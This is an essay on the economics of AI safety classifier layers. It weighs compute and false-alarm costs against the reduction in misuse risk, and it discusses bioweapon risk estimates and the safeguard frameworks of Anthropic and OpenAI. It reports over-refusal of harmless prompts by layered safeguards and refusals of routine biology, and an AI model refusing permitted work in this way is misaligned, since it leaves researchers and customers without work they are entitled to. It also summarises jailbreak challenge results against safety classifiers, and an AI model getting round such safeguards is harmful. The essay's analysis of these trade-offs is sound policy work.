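| f, flag rate | 0.05% | Anthropic's newest published weapons classifier |
| v, value lost per false alarm | 10 cents | One in 10,000 drives away a customer worth $1,000 |
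| M, yearly upkeep | Zero at first | Added below |

Computing costs 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The layer flags 150 million exchanges a year, which at 10 cents each costs $15 million. The total is $115 million.

Dividing the layer's yearly cost by the loss from an attack gives the smallest reduction in yearly risk that would justify the layer. For an attack that does $10 billion of harm, the layer has to lower the yearly chance by 1.15 percentage points, for example from 2% to 0.85%. For a $1 trillion disaster, a reduction of 0.0115 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,700, is enough.

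### The provider's answer and the public's

Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, of which the provider would bear $50 billion in damages and lost business and outsiders would bear the rest. If the layer lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an average of $1 billion of harm a year, including $50 million to the provider. A provider that counted only its own losses would not spend $115 million on the layer to avoid $50 million in expected losses.

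The public's costs are higher too, because a false alarm that costs the provider 10 cents may cost the customer $2 in lost time. At $2 each, the false alarms cost $300 million, which brings the total cost of the layer to $400 million. The public still has a net gain of $600 million.

On these assumptions, the public gains from any layer that lowers the chance by more than 0.04 points, while the provider gains only if the reduction exceeds 0.23 points. Between those figures, the layer benefits the public but loses the provider money. Courts or regulators could change that by making the provider bear more of the loss. In the 0.1-point example, the provider's share would have to rise from 5% to 11.5% for it to break even.

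### Which input matters most?

Upkeep might cost $50 million a year. Fifty staff at $600,000 each would cost $30 million. Paying reviewers $25 an hour to read one flag in ten, at three minutes per flag, would cost about $19 million. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it paid bounties of up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, so twenty bounties at the maximum would add $900,000.

| Change from the first calculation | Total yearly cost | Cut needed for a $10 billion loss | Cut needed for a $1 trillion loss |
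|---|---|---|---|
| None | $115 million | 1.15 points | 0.0115 points |
| Upkeep of $50 million | $165 million | 1.65 points | 0.0165 points |
| False alarms cost $1 each | $250 million | 2.5 points | 0.025 points |
| Flag rate of 5% | $1.6 billion | 16 points | 0.16 points |
| Overhead of 24% | $2.4 billion | 24 points | 0.24 points |
| Flag rate of 5% and $1 each | $15.1 billion | Impossible | 1.5 points |

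In the first calculation, computing costs nearly seven times as much as false alarms, but modest changes can reverse this. At 1% overhead, false alarms cost more than computing once each one costs more than 67 cents, or once the flag rate exceeds 0.33%. A provider with an efficient classifier should therefore monitor false alarms as closely as computing costs. At 24% overhead, each false alarm would have to cost $16 for the total to match the cost of computing.

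Some overheads are still high. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. On an annual compute bill of $10 billion, that would be $2 billion a year. To break even, the monitoring would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, deals with securing research environments and monitoring models' written reasoning, so the 20% may apply mainly to the company's own use of its models. In that case, the actual cost could be much smaller.

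### Why the second layer is worth less than the first

The benefit of another layer is the harm it prevents that existing layers would have let through. Suppose an unscreened model creates a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. A first classifier that stops 90% of attacks lowers that chance by 1.8 percentage points and saves an expected $180 million a year, more than its $115 million cost. A second classifier that stops 90% of the remaining attacks lowers the chance by only 0.18 points and saves $18 million. It saves even less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first.

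Adding a layer can increase false alarms. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured refusals on 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The model alone refused 8%, and adding either a guard model or a probe on the model's middle layers raised that to 26%. A system that used both and refused whatever either one refused would turn away between 26% and 44% of these prompts, depending on how far their mistakes overlapped. With an added instruction that primed it to refuse, the model refused 39% of the same prompts and 86% of those in OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Ordinary customers rarely write prompts like these, so the rates on live traffic would be far lower.

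A second stage that reviews the first stage's flags is better value when false alarms are the main cost. If the first stage flags 5% of what it screens and each flag costs 10 cents, clearing 99% of the flags would save nearly $1.5 billion a year.

### Estimating how much a layer helps

Δp is the hardest input to estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a method in which the developer first estimates the yearly harm if it never released the model, and then if it released the model without safeguards. Red-teaming measures how many extra hours the safeguards add for an attacker. To estimate the harm that remains with safeguards in place, the developer combines this measurement with an estimate of how much effort attackers are willing to make.

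For example, suppose ten people a year would use an unguarded model in a serious attempt at an attack, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 1%. If the layer leads six of the ten to give up before they find a jailbreak, it lowers that chance by 0.6 percentage points. That is about half the reduction needed to justify the layer's cost if an attack would cause a $10 billion loss, and about 50 times the reduction needed if the loss would be $1 trillion.

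In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got through all eight, and they needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Anthropic expects making a weapon to take months, so 50 more hours may not deter someone who is ready to do it. It is more encouraging that the other 335 didn't get through all eight, although some of them may have lost interest.

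### Harms that happen every day

Self-harm and harassment are common enough that a provider can count cases instead of guessing at the chance of a disaster. At the 2022 rate of 0.04%, 300 billion exchanges would include 120 million that involve self-harm. Suppose a classifier adds 1% to the computing and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000, and each wrong flag costs 10 cents. The classifier would then cost $130 million a year. If a life is valued at $13 million, it would have to prevent ten deaths a year to justify that cost.

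If the provider has 200 million users and they die by suicide at the world average of about nine per 100,000 a year, 18,000 of them will die this way each year. The layer would need to prevent one in 1,800 of those deaths, which seems a low bar. Whether it does depends on what happens after a message is flagged, since flagging alone doesn't prevent a death. A provider can investigate this by giving flagged users one of two carefully designed responses and comparing what they write in the following weeks, and could have a useful answer within months.

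The case for a separate layer is weaker for harassment. At the 2022 rate of 0.017%, there would be 51 million hateful threats a year. If the classifier catches 90% of them and each catch prevents $1 of harm, the benefit is $46 million, far below the layer's cost of $130 million. But a provider that already runs the self-harm classifier can train it to recognise threats as well. That adds almost no computing cost and about $30 million in false alarms, so the benefit exceeds the added cost.

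### Material that is illegal in itself

A provider may not distribute child abuse images, even if blocking them would cost more than its estimate of the harm. American law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or knowingly possess them, with no exception for high compliance costs. Legislators have already decided that no benefit to the provider or its customers could justify the material.

The law leaves the provider some choices, including whether to search for material it doesn't yet know about. Cost rarely matters much in these choices. If comparing an image with a database of known material costs a hundredth of a cent, checking a billion images costs $100,000.

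Accuracy matters more, because a mistaken report can put an innocent person under police investigation. In 2022 The New York Times described a father whom Google reported after he photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. If a wrong report does $10,000 of harm and a five-minute check by a reviewer costs $2, checking each new image pays as long as it prevents at least one wrong report per 5,000 images checked.

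### Disasters that may never happen

If the yearly chance of a biological attack is one in 8,700, a provider would wait 8,700 years on average to see one, so it can't learn Δp from experience. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that Anthropic had found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, including by asking for help in making a virus more harmful. A provider can't tell from such cases how often an attempt would succeed.

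*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains the closest thing to a published calculation. It estimates how AI coaching in both laboratory work and planning would change the risk of individuals or very small groups starting an epidemic. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. On average, roughly one in 20 million of them would try in a given year, and about a fifth of attempts would grow into an epidemic. Multiplying 981,000 by these two rates gives a yearly chance of about 1%, up from 0.15% without the coaching.

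Righetti put the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) reviewed the work, and their typical estimate of the increase was about 6,000 deaths. These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

The estimated $100 billion yearly loss covers all AI systems and assumes no new safeguards. A layer that costs $115 million needs to remove only about 0.12% of that loss, so the first good weapons classifier looks well worth its cost. Later layers have less loss left to remove. Suppose one provider's models account for a tenth of the $100 billion, and existing safeguards already remove 95% of that. The remaining loss is $500 million a year, and another layer has to remove 23% of it to cover its cost, or 46%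 with the reviewers' lower estimate. At the bottom of Righetti's range, the remaining loss is about $44 million, so no layer at this price could be worth its cost. At the top, removing 1% would be enough.

The decision therefore depends on a judgement about small probabilities and on whether the layer catches the right people. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine science more often than test requests with a hidden biosecurity risk. LatchBio makes software for biologists, who suffer from such refusals, and it couldn't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the companies' other safeguards. If the result holds for classifiers, a broader filter could add a lot to the cost of false alarms while barely increasing Δp.

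### How providers say they decide

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a calculation of this kind for a particular layer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each of its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. GovAI notes that Anthropic can decide to proceed and still use these reports to say that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high.

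In its February report, Anthropic said that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and staying at the frontier lets the company do useful things. Webull reported in August that Anthropic still held this view but conceded that the balance could shift as its models improve. The test covers the company's whole business, so a company could pass it even with a wasteful classifier or too few layers of screening.

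In its February report, Anthropic doubted that screening for every use that might contribute to a new kind of biological weapon would be worth the damage to beneficial research. Four months later it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. By then it had concluded that the model could give attackers help they could not find anywhere else, which would raise Δp a great deal. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had given less priority to offline monitoring for weapons misuse because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough". That is a sensible reason to cut back a layer, since an alert that leads to no action prevents no harm, but Anthropic gave no figures.

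OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, the company won't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI has since placed Astra at the higher "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet American and European legal requirements, covers smaller disasters, those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It describes estimating how severe and likely a harm is, then deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.

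A capability threshold is more practical than the formula because it can be tested. OpenAI can check whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but nobody can measure whether a classifier lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.01 points. The threshold is also harder for an executive under pressure to argue away. However, "sufficiently" is not quantified, so the rule gives little guidance on when to stop adding layers.

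The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival. In the formula, the rival's model lowers Δp because a blocked attacker can use that model instead.

### Are invented probabilities worse than none?

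Anyone can use the formula to justify or reject a layer by choosing Δp, and a figure such as 0.0115 points looks more scientific than the guesses behind it. Righetti notes that two researchers, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Many specialists prefer "semi-quantitative" assessments of terrorism, which combine rough numbers with a description of the threat. Anthropic took a largely qualitative approach in 2025. It committed to find the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way, but not to adopt measures whose costs were disproportionate to their benefits.

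Calling a cost "disproportionate" still means comparing it with the benefit. A provider that spends $115 million on a layer, or declines to, acts as if the benefit is worth more or less than that. Writing down the inputs to this comparison lets other people dispute them. Righetti put his model online so that readers could substitute their own numbers.

The formula is most useful for working backwards from the cost of a layer to the reduction in risk that would justify it. The user then doesn't need an exact probability, only a view on whether the true reduction is larger or smaller than that. A first weapons classifier at 1% overhead is worth its cost across almost all of Righetti's range. Another layer on top of good ones is worth its cost in only part of the range, and a provider that claims to know whether it is worth adding is overstating its evidence.

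A large enough potential loss can seem to justify any screening layer, but it can also raise the estimated cost of false alarms. A layer that costs $115 million would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of another $16 trillion pandemic by only one in 139,000. But if a broad biology filter delayed a vaccine that would have stopped the next pandemic, the loss could also run to trillions of dollars, and an estimated average cost of 10 cents or $2 per blocked request would be far too low.
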